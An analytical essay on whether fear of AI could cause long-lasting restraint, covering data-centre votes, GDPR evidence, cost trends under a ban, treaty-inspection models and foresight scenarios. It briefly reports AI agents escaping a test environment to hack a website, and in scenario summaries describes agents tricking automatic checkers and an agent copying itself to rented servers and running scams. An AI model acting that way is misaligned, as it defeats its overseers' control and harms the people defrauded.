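| Local data-centre votes | Indirectly, through computing power | Indirectly, in the same way | Some require reviews or a vote |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for some uses and dangerous models | Yes |
| California and New York frontier laws | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | Yes, voluntarily |
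| Paris Call | No | No | Yes, voluntarily |

### Model releases and investment in the same months

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Leaders of Google DeepMind's parent company joined the endorsement, but Google DeepMind then released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

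Research inside the laboratories was speeding up too. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) describes an investigation by the research group METR, which concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speedup. The share of Anthropic's AI research tasks led by its own AI rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent by August.

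Investors reacted to the elections, however. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell sharply on fears of slower data-centre construction. A few months earlier, in March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) had put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion.

Nothing in these numbers looks like restraint yet. But seven weeks is a short time to change a research programme, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the September pledges.

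### What happened to apps after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of a broad technology rule's effects come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how companies handle Europeans' personal data since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million smartphone apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters.

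Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the new apps that were never released may matter more. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also means fewer successful ones. Janssen and colleagues modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market. They estimated that, in the long run, the GDPR reduced both total app use and the benefit to users by about a third. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained. Other changes in the app store could also explain part of the drop, because the store serves the whole world and it is hard to find a comparison group the law didn't affect.

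In 2018 Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated that after the GDPR took effect, European technology ventures received 17.6 per cent fewer investment deals per week and 39.6 per cent less money in the average deal, relative to American ventures. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less processing.

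These losses are large, but they are losses of products and investment in particular markets. Developers still released new apps at half the earlier rate, and phones and networks kept improving. A market can also resume growing after a one-off fall. For example, a market that shrank by a third and then grew by 10 per cent a year would regain its old size in a little over four years, though it would still be smaller than it would have been without the rule. The comparisons with America also don't show whether the money disappeared or moved there. Long stagnation would require progress to stop nearly everywhere, including in whatever country received the money.

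The GDPR also applied to everyone, including a student with one app and no lawyer. California's AI law exempts small developers from its main duties. Europe's rules for high-risk AI cover many more companies, so they are more likely to repeat the GDPR's effect on apps, but these are the rules Europe chose to delay.

### Warnings that alarm people, and people who aren't alarmed enough

During a test, 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to escape a controlled environment and hack a website. Amodei then called for a slower pace. Gardels (2026), the editor of *Noema*, responded to these events in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. Gardels welcomes a prudent pause but doubts that it is enough, because the companies' admission of danger leaves people wondering whether anyone can keep such systems under control.

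It is a plausible account of how warnings could turn into a demand to shut AI down, but the polls don't show that happening in September. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent at the end of September. Bloomberg reports that the March figure was up 11 points in a year, so the big rise came before September. Gallup (2026) found a smaller shift in the same direction, with trust in businesses to use AI responsibly falling from 31 to 27 per cent after two years of improvement.

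Bregman, a historian, thinks people are far too calm about AI. He used to believe the sceptics but changed his mind after checking their record. The engineer Dan Luu reviewed 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, and judged 25 of them wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman says events are five months ahead of that scenario.

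Bregman's comparison is a good reason to stop listening to people who say AI doesn't work, but a weaker reason to expect the catastrophe, because a forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about its goals. Barnett also expected rapid progress, but he worries about excessive restriction, so the comparison doesn't help to choose between Barnett and Kokotajlo.

The evidence up to December 2026 fits Bensinger's prediction of underreaction better than the fear of overreaction. If the danger is nearly as great as many AI researchers believe, voluntary audits and published safety plans are a small response. Someone who thinks the danger is slight could reasonably say that the data-centre votes are already an overreaction. Both mistakes could happen together if towns blocked the computers that ordinary users need while laboratories kept automating their research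 with the computers they already had.

### Signs that a lasting restraint was forming

New models could keep appearing for some time after companies had stopped preparing for later ones, just as American reactors kept opening after new orders stopped. Data-centre construction, chip orders and power contracts would show a slowdown earlier. Cancellations in places without restrictions would be especially worrying, because they would mean that investors expected the rules to spread.

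The wording of a licensing law would also matter. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September, calls for licences that force companies to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before developing them as well as before releasing them. Taken literally, that is the kind of proof that Barnett fears would make a licensing law a de facto ban. One could check whether a law had become a ban by counting the licences the regulator granted and measuring how long each took.

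The motive for a moratorium may become clearer once its stated reason no longer applies. A Texas halt on construction that ended under new rules would resemble the European halt on GM approvals. If towns kept their bans after companies had agreed to pay for power and water, opposition to AI itself would be the more likely explanation.

A lasting restraint would probably need support from both American parties, because a law that only one party wants could be repealed if the other wins the next election. According to Labow, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. A limit that survived a change of government would be much stronger evidence of lasting restraint, as would campaign groups that still had money and members after several years without a frightening incident.

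Long stagnation would also require more than one country to restrain AI. Aguirre notes that 22 countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Matching American and Chinese limits on training, with inspectors and no end date, would matter far more than further declarations.

There is little sign yet of the stigma that Miller hopes for. Gallup reports that young adults in America have become more negative about AI but continue to adopt it. If they began to give it up, that would be a warning that the stigma was forming.

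## Whether a worldwide ban could hold for decades

Long stagnation needs a restraint that lasts for decades and covers every country able to build advanced AI. Matthew Barnett thinks that would probably take a global police state. He compares the problem to tax havens. Most governments want other countries to tax capital properly, but a country that taxes it less attracts money from the rest, so tax havens have survived repeated attempts to close them. He expects a country that broke an AI ban to gain far more than a tax haven does.

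Countries have also managed to coordinate partially on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, but the United States later won an exemption for its own companies. An AI ban could fail in the same way, with most countries complying and a powerful one opting out.

### How quickly the cost of breaking a ban falls

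Barnett also argues that breaking a ban gets cheaper every year. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he supposes that an international ban makes computer hardware 1,000 per cent more expensive, so that a training run costs eleven times as much. If the price of computation halves every two or three years, the training run falls back to its original price in seven to ten years, despite the ban.

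Hardware now improves faster than he assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same average rate for the past six decades, so this isn't only a recent boom. At 49 per cent a year, the elevenfold increase would disappear in six years.

Better algorithms and training data also reduce how much computation a developer needs. Barnett used an estimate from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time, 8.4 months, for language models up to 2023. Some newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 per cent chance that it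 is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

The gains from hardware and software multiply. With current figures, Barnett's example looks like this:

| Assumption | Computing power per dollar | Computation needed | Time to cancel an elevenfold cost increase |
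|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's figures, hardware only | Doubles every 2–3 years | Unchanged | 7–10 years |
| Barnett's figures, both | Doubles every 2–3 years | Halves every 9 months | About 2 years |
| Current, hardware only | Grows 49% a year | Unchanged | 6 years |
| Current, low software estimate | Grows 49% a year | Falls twofold a year | 2.2 years |
| Current, best software guess | Grows 49% a year | Falls tenfold a year | 11 months |
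| Current, high software estimate | Grows 49% a year | Falls fiftyfold a year | 7 months |

The absolute price of computation is falling too. Barnett's figure of 10^24 operations for a human-level system comes from a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power. At the rate of decline Epoch AI estimates, that many operations would cost about $300,000 now, down from $1 million in 2023, and would fall to $40,000 in five years. Nobody yet knows how to train such a system with so little computation.

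### Whether costs would keep falling under a ban

All these rates come from a period when companies trained ever larger models, and a ban would change that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more computation.

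This weakens one of Barnett's reasons for expecting a police state. He thought algorithms improved mostly through small experiments and published ideas, so stopping that progress would mean suppressing free speech. If the largest gains need large training runs, inspectors who prevent those runs will also slow progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop improving if developers stop adding computing power. It also suggests that researchers limited to little computing power might learn to use it better, as some universities do now.

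Catching up is also easier than advancing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed to reach modest levels of capability had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000, while progress at the frontier came mainly from larger training runs. Developers can also catch up cheaply through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a stronger one, but only if the stronger model already exists. During a worldwide halt, the cost of matching existing systems would probably fall much faster than the cost of building the more advanced systems that the ban was meant to prevent.

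The slower rates in the table are therefore a better guide to a strict ban, but even at those rates the ban would last only two to six years. To last for decades, it would have to raise costs far more than elevenfold or stop them from falling.

### Displacement or surveillance

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists some ways around a loosely enforced ban. (He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) Smugglers could move chips to countries that refuse inspection, and researchers could move there too. Governments that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military data centres.

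The usual reference for a ban strict enough to prevent this is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery.

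Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

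If anyone could train a catastrophic AI at home, governments would have to watch everyone to enforce a ban. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can dispatch the police. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. This surveillance wouldn't stop a government that wanted the AI for itself, so the world would also need an authority able to overrule governments.

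Matthew Barnett quotes the Panopticon passage to show what an indefinite AI pause might require, but Bostrom wrote it while asking what would make it safe to *continue* developing technology. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising", and that succeeding would mean permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He also deliberately says little about the dangers of surveillance and world government, and doesn't judge whether they outweigh the benefits.

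He also mentions narrower controls that would protect against some dangers. For example, governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Similar controls may be possible for AI because of the chips it needs.

### Chips as a means of control

A handful of factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips. They depend on similarly few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Peter Barnett thinks inspectors could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Most existing AI computing power, though, is in a fairly small number of large data centres. The largest that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

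For now, governments could restrict frontier training without watching private homes. They would still need inspections that rivals trusted, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

This advantage could last a long time if it depended only on factories, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. But better algorithms will probably erode it sooner. Training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips, and the draft treaty from MIRI's researchers would let people keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, 16 chips could do the same training in the same time after just under four years, or after nearly thirteen if it only halved each year. A ban that slowed algorithmic research could make the advantage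 last longer, and Peter Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

Containing a dangerous model that somebody had already trained would be much harder. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The best open models fit into about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The price of running a model of a given ability also falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Inspectors would have to control small clusters as well as large ones, and enforcement would start to resemble the kind Bostrom describes.

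Peter Barnett wants governments to prepare now by requiring new chips to report their location and by encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He warns that it may become too late without anyone noticing.

### When stopping is in a government's interest

The argument from defection assumes that a government always gains by breaking a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a model in which two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. The paper bases that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

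What the states do depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the contest is, and how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. The model has four possible worlds:

| World | What the states do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe much more than defeat |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone |
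| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of defeat outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly level |

Their formulas show how much fear a pause requires when the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two values they illustrate. A government will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe is worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. It will pause while its rival races only if that multiple is about 8.9 or more. Between those values, the states are in the world of Trust, where diplomacy could decide the outcome.

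Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily pass 1.6, so the argument has some force. But a government can reject it by refusing to believe the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they think it is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but not evidence that a major power would give up an advantage because of it.

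The model is also less relevant to a ban lasting decades than its conclusion suggests. In the model, states choose only once, and a "pause" is a temporary halt that removes the danger, after which one of them still wins. It therefore shows when governments would prefer a slower and safer route to superintelligence, not when they would agree never to build it. Roussel and colleagues also expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more states.

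### Why an agreement may have a time limit

Governments that want a pause have to catch any rival that cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this gets harder over time, even if everybody has complied so far. In its main example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. This is longer than the leader's six-month lead because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn as it catches up.

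If the follower started cheating after a year of full compliance, it could catch up in 8.6 months, because it would have more computing power by then. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though its visible lead hadn't changed.

More inspection can make up for the lost time, but only up to a point. To deter cheating, inspections must detect it at an average rate of at least 0.383 ÷ *w* per month, where *w* is the number of months available to respond and 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Above a rate of 0.0556 per month, the burden of inspection would outweigh what each country gains from the agreement. The two limits meet when *w* is 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

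Halving the cost of inspection extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. If both sides commit to equal amounts of safety research and inspectors check that they do it, the limit rises to 25.5 months because cooperation becomes more valuable. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the limit in the main example.

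These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, even though the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts if it restarted on schedule after three years. Deterrence is a weak standard, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

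The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it makes agreements harder to sustain between rivals that are nearly level. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the assumed cost of inspection no agreement would work. Roussel and colleagues also find that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. Bostrom puts the current lead at only a few months, which would make a pause harder to sustain today.

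But Gan's time limit exists because computing power keeps growing. If an agreement also stopped factories from adding to the world's stock of AI chips, the time available to respond would no longer shrink for that reason. Stopping production is possible because the chip industry is so concentrated, but it would extend the restraint from AI to computer hardware and so make wider stagnation more likely.

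### Delay, displacement and coercion

Matthew Barnett argues against a long pause, warning both that it could last indefinitely and that countries would break it. He acknowledges the tension between these warnings, and says that the difficulty of enforcement can be seen either as a reason to think a long pause infeasible or as a measure of the harm in attempting one. Either could be right, but the more likely countries are to break a ban, the less likely permanent stagnation is.

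If governments won't accept intrusive enforcement, a ban would probably delay advanced AI by some years, until a secret programme or a country that never joined built it. The countries that obeyed would lose influence over its development. This would not be stagnation, though it could be very bad, particularly if the developers were careless.

A permanent halt would probably need the coercion that Barnett fears. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Enforcement might also get easier over time. The Panopticon depends on cheap cameras, cheap data storage and software that can interpret what people are doing, and a ban that froze AI at today's level would leave the authorities with models capable of that interpretation. Barnett's calculation includes how cheaper computation helps people break a ban, but not how much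 it helps the police enforce one.

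## How foresight studies model stagnation

Foresight researchers have already described a future in which a police state enforces a ban on AI. They work out several possible futures so that governments and companies can plan for more than the one they expect. Most of them don't predict which future will happen, and their methods differ in how far they allow for stagnation caused by fear.

### Futures sorted by type

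Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii, sorted images of the future into four archetypes: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. A planning group writes a story of each type. In a discipline story, people decide that endless growth is harmful or can't last, and organise society around another value, such as survival, faith or nature. A society that gave up advanced AI out of fear would fit the discipline archetype.

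The method makes planners consider a future they might otherwise skip, but it doesn't explain why a society would choose discipline or what might end it. An AI ban could also fit more than one type, since a country might keep growing for decades under a ban or collapse because of a problem it couldn't solve.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "1984", humans run an Orwellian surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research, and progress towards superintelligence stops permanently. In "Reversion", people go back to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. Tegmark imagines this happening after an engineered pandemic kills everyone who understands science.

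The surveillance state could keep its hospitals and power stations, and perhaps improve them, whereas farmers without science would have little defence against a new plague. Both futures would be hard to reverse, because the state could silence anyone who proposed lifting the ban, and the farmers would no longer know how to rebuild what they had lost.

Superintelligence also never arrives in "Self-destruction", because people wipe themselves out first, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. In "Gatekeeper", people build a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from building another. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, but technological progress stops for ever, so building superintelligence does not rule out stagnation.

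In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort futures first by whether AI progress fizzles out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form and whether the result is good or bad for people. In the world they call AI-Fizzle, AI still matters but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. They note that many people blame politics for nuclear power's disappointment and raise the possibility that politics could also hold back AI, but they don't develop the idea.

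AI-Fizzle therefore covers both a technical failure and a political one. That is reasonable in a short essay, but researchers could end a technical failure with a discovery, while ending a political one would require a change in the law or in public opinion.

### The British government's combinations

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) came out of work for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a lot and are hard to predict:

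- how capable AI becomes;
- who owns it and can get access to it;
- how safe it is;
- how widely people use it;
- how well countries cooperate.

With two extremes for each, there are 32 combinations. The officials removed those that made little sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

Progress is slowest in the "AI Disappoints" scenario. AI systems keep making mistakes, good data runs short, and delays to several prominent products set off a brief financial crisis. Investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing. Many AI researchers despair because they think they could fix the faults if they still had funding. The public is mostly indifferent, and some companies stop mentioning that their products use AI in case it hurts sales.

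A different scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", includes a public backlash, but people protest and strike over unemployment and poverty more than over safety. The strikes have limited effect in heavily automated industries because the machines keep working. The Government Office for Science also compares AI with genetically modified crops, which British farmers and shoppers used less partly because of public hostility. It judges that no such hostility to AI had yet developed.

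The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the scenarios in June. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. It also replaces "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", because officials now think AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest score for capability now means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. In "Open Frontier", it slows similarly because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Opposition to AI is stronger than in the earlier slow scenario. Populist parties campaign against it in "Slow Burn", and some organisations avoid using it, particularly in healthcare, education and criminal justice. So fear limits how people use AI, but the slowdown in research has other causes.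 In "Take-Off", the fastest scenario, mass protests don't stop development.

An annex helps explain this pattern. In all five scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumes that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented AI from taking the course described. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. These choices are sensible for that purpose, but they exclude fear-driven stagnation from the results. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene.

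The scenarios also end in 2030, with a short outlook to 2040, so they don't cover enough time to show long stagnation. The outlook for "Slow Burn" describes nearly the opposite problem, that a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions used to slow progress.

### The Plateau and other branching stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. Its researchers then wrote year-by-year stories and revised them with 20 outside experts.

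The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, each of which splits into two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI becomes a set of cheap, narrow tools | A mild AI winter, or a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and gain market power | Rapid growth that leaves workers behind, or companies that governments can't challenge |
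| Diplomacy | An AI escapes its developer and governments start to cooperate | A licensing treaty, or an unstable pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | A long stand-off, or a war over Taiwan |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | Humans lose control, or developers in several countries share the lead |

In "Plateau", companies run out of good data on the internet, and making synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. Companies also train agents with automatic checkers, but the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of doing the task. A trade war and a looming recession make investors cautious. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model.

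The gamble fails in the first ending, "A bright winter". The new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and many start-ups close. People still have cheap coding assistants and research tools, and more time to get used to them. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life. The slump lasts only a year or two and ends without the repeal of any law.

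In the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble works. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards in December 2027. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery companies and local governments. Large crowds protest in the capitals, and the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

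In this ending, fear leads to a law that restricts publication but not training, and AI development speeds up despite the public's fear. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the computing power used for training grows faster than the trend in 2029, because companies are rushing to build closed models that can defend against the attacks.

The Centre finished these stories in April 2025, and "Plateau" is already out of date. In that story, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but real models were then solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The causes it describes could still produce a slowdown later.

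Fear has more influence in "Diplomacy". FrontierAI's agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams, before anyone shuts it down. The American president asks companies to pause new deployments, but research resumes by the middle of 2028. Avoiding AI becomes a way of life for millions of people. In 2029 another company asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those used only inside companies. Neither country's leader will risk falling behind, so they restrict only the public release of more capable models.

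In the ending called "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception inside a model, and many countries sign a treaty that limits capability. The signatories review the limit every year and can raise it by a supermajority vote, which they do in 2032. This is a rare example in the foresight literature of a restriction that includes a procedure for relaxing it. But because raising the limit requires a supermajority, a nervous minority could keep it in place for decades.

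In "Unstable pause", the pause covers only releases. Companies continue the dangerous work of improving their models in private, and outside safety researchers can't study the systems they are trying to make safe.

The Centre for Future Generations considered public backlash as a factor, defining it as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting, out of fear, to shut down AI progress completely. That is far above the 30 per cent of Americans who favoured a halt in Quinnipiac's poll. The Centre left backlash out of its nine main factors because its effects are indirect, such as making a treaty more likely. This kept the number of combinations manageable, but because the study treats a treaty as either existing or not, it can't show whether fear would keep one in force for fifty years.

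### The probability of a "cultural plateau"

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give fear a much larger role, and put numbers on it. They ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years and find four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
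3. Alignment: powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

A cultural plateau needs a ban that remains stable throughout. A ban on anything more powerful than current systems would have a fuzzy boundary, so the study also considers banning all machine learning, or even programming languages. It identifies three obstacles: people don't agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want its benefits, and each competitor fears that the others will continue developing it.

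They think the world might overcome these obstacles through public debate or persuasion by AI systems, or after accidents. Powerful people might also ban AI to protect their own position, which would give them a reason to keep the ban even if the danger passed.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by treating the four ways as layers of protection and multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people. One, a "cultural plateau fan", gives the layers success rates of 5, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the chance that AI destroys humanity is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48 per cent. If a ban were impossible, the chance would be about 68 per cent.

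The 30 per cent applies only if there is no technical plateau, so the overall chance that a ban saves humanity is 28.5 per cent. Two of the other characters, the "strong optimist" and the "pessimist", both put this overall chance at 9 per cent. The optimist thinks a ban would work 90 per cent of the time and the pessimist only 10 per cent, but the optimist expects technical barriers to stop AI first.

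These figures are not forecasts by the three philosophers, who conclude only that the risk of destruction is significant, at least 5 per cent. Breaking the question into parts is still better than making a single guess, because readers can see which parts they disagree with.

But the model counts a cultural plateau as a success without accounting for what people would lose. It also excludes other dangers, which readers have to add themselves. At the illustrative background risk used earlier, one in a thousand per year, a civilisation would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting two thousand years. The model would also count a ban that collapsed after a century as a failure, although the people living through it would experience a very long stagnation.

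Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the precedents are weak. They cite the Hindenburg airship disaster and Three Mile Island as accidents that held back a technology, but note that no such case has lasted a thousand years. Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than they suggest, even for stagnation lasting decades, because American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident.

### The futures compared

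| Future | Cause of the slowdown | Duration | Reversibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's "1984" | A surveillance state bans some AI research | Permanent | Very hard while the state survives | No superintelligence and little freedom |
| Tegmark's "Reversion" | People abandon modern technology | Permanent | Very hard, because the knowledge is gone | Little defence against disease or disaster |
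| Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" | A superintelligence blocks any other | Permanent | Probably impossible | Useful robots but no further progress |
| Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle | Technical limits and cost, possibly politics | Not specified | Depends on the cause | AI is useful but disappoints |
| "AI Disappoints", Government Office for Science | Unreliable systems, scarce data, departing investors | Several years | Easy if research recovers | Very small gains in productivity |
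| "Slow Burn", Government Office for Science | Limits on computing power, data and design | From 2028, with no set end | Possible, perhaps suddenly | Little extra growth, few lost jobs |
| "A bright winter", Centre for Future Generations | Data shortage and weak investment | A year or two | Easy | Failed start-ups, cheap and widespread AI |
| "Diplomacy", Centre for Future Generations | An AI incident leads to limits on release | A few years | Good under the treaty, unclear otherwise | Research continues while the public waits |
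| Cultural plateau, Cappelen and colleagues | A worldwide ban on dangerous research | Thousands of years | Low by definition | Humanity survives AI; the model ignores other losses |

Foresight studies give little explanation of how permanent stagnation would come about, and the slowdowns they explain well are mostly short and have technical causes. Hardly anyone has described fear-driven restraint lasting between twenty and a hundred years. This gap is strange because the restraints on nuclear power and on genetically modified crops in Europe both fall within that range.

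The table can't show how likely these scenarios are. Officials chose the five British scenarios for variety, so the fact that two involve a slowdown doesn't mean the chance of one is 40 per cent. The Centre for Future Generations dropped a combination it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers, in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. A story with named companies and dates is also easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

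Scenarios are much better at finding weaknesses in a plan. "Unstable pause" shows how a limit on releases could leave safety researchers without the models they need, a problem a government could fix before signing any agreement. A ministry could also use "Slow Burn" to check whether its budget depends on productivity gains that might not arrive.

### A missing feedback loop

The full argument about stagnation involves a feedback loop. People fear AI and restrict it, so society gets worse at solving its problems, and the harm from those unsolved problems makes people more fearful. None of these studies models that loop. The closest is "AI Disappoints", in which the Government Office for Science asks whether slower development might reduce investment and so slow development further. Cappelen and colleagues describe a process that works against a ban, in which people build AI so deeply into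 their lives and economies that it becomes harder to resist.

What follows is a suggestion for such a model, and nobody has tested it. In its simplest form, it would be:

change in strictness per decade = (k × p × r − m) × current strictness

Here k is how many unsolved problems each unit of restriction adds, p is how much extra fear of AI each of those problems causes, and r is how much extra restriction that fear produces. The last term, m, is the share of the restriction that would disappear each decade anyway, as people lost interest, companies lobbied and rival countries moved ahead. The restriction grows if k × p × r is larger than m, and fades otherwise.

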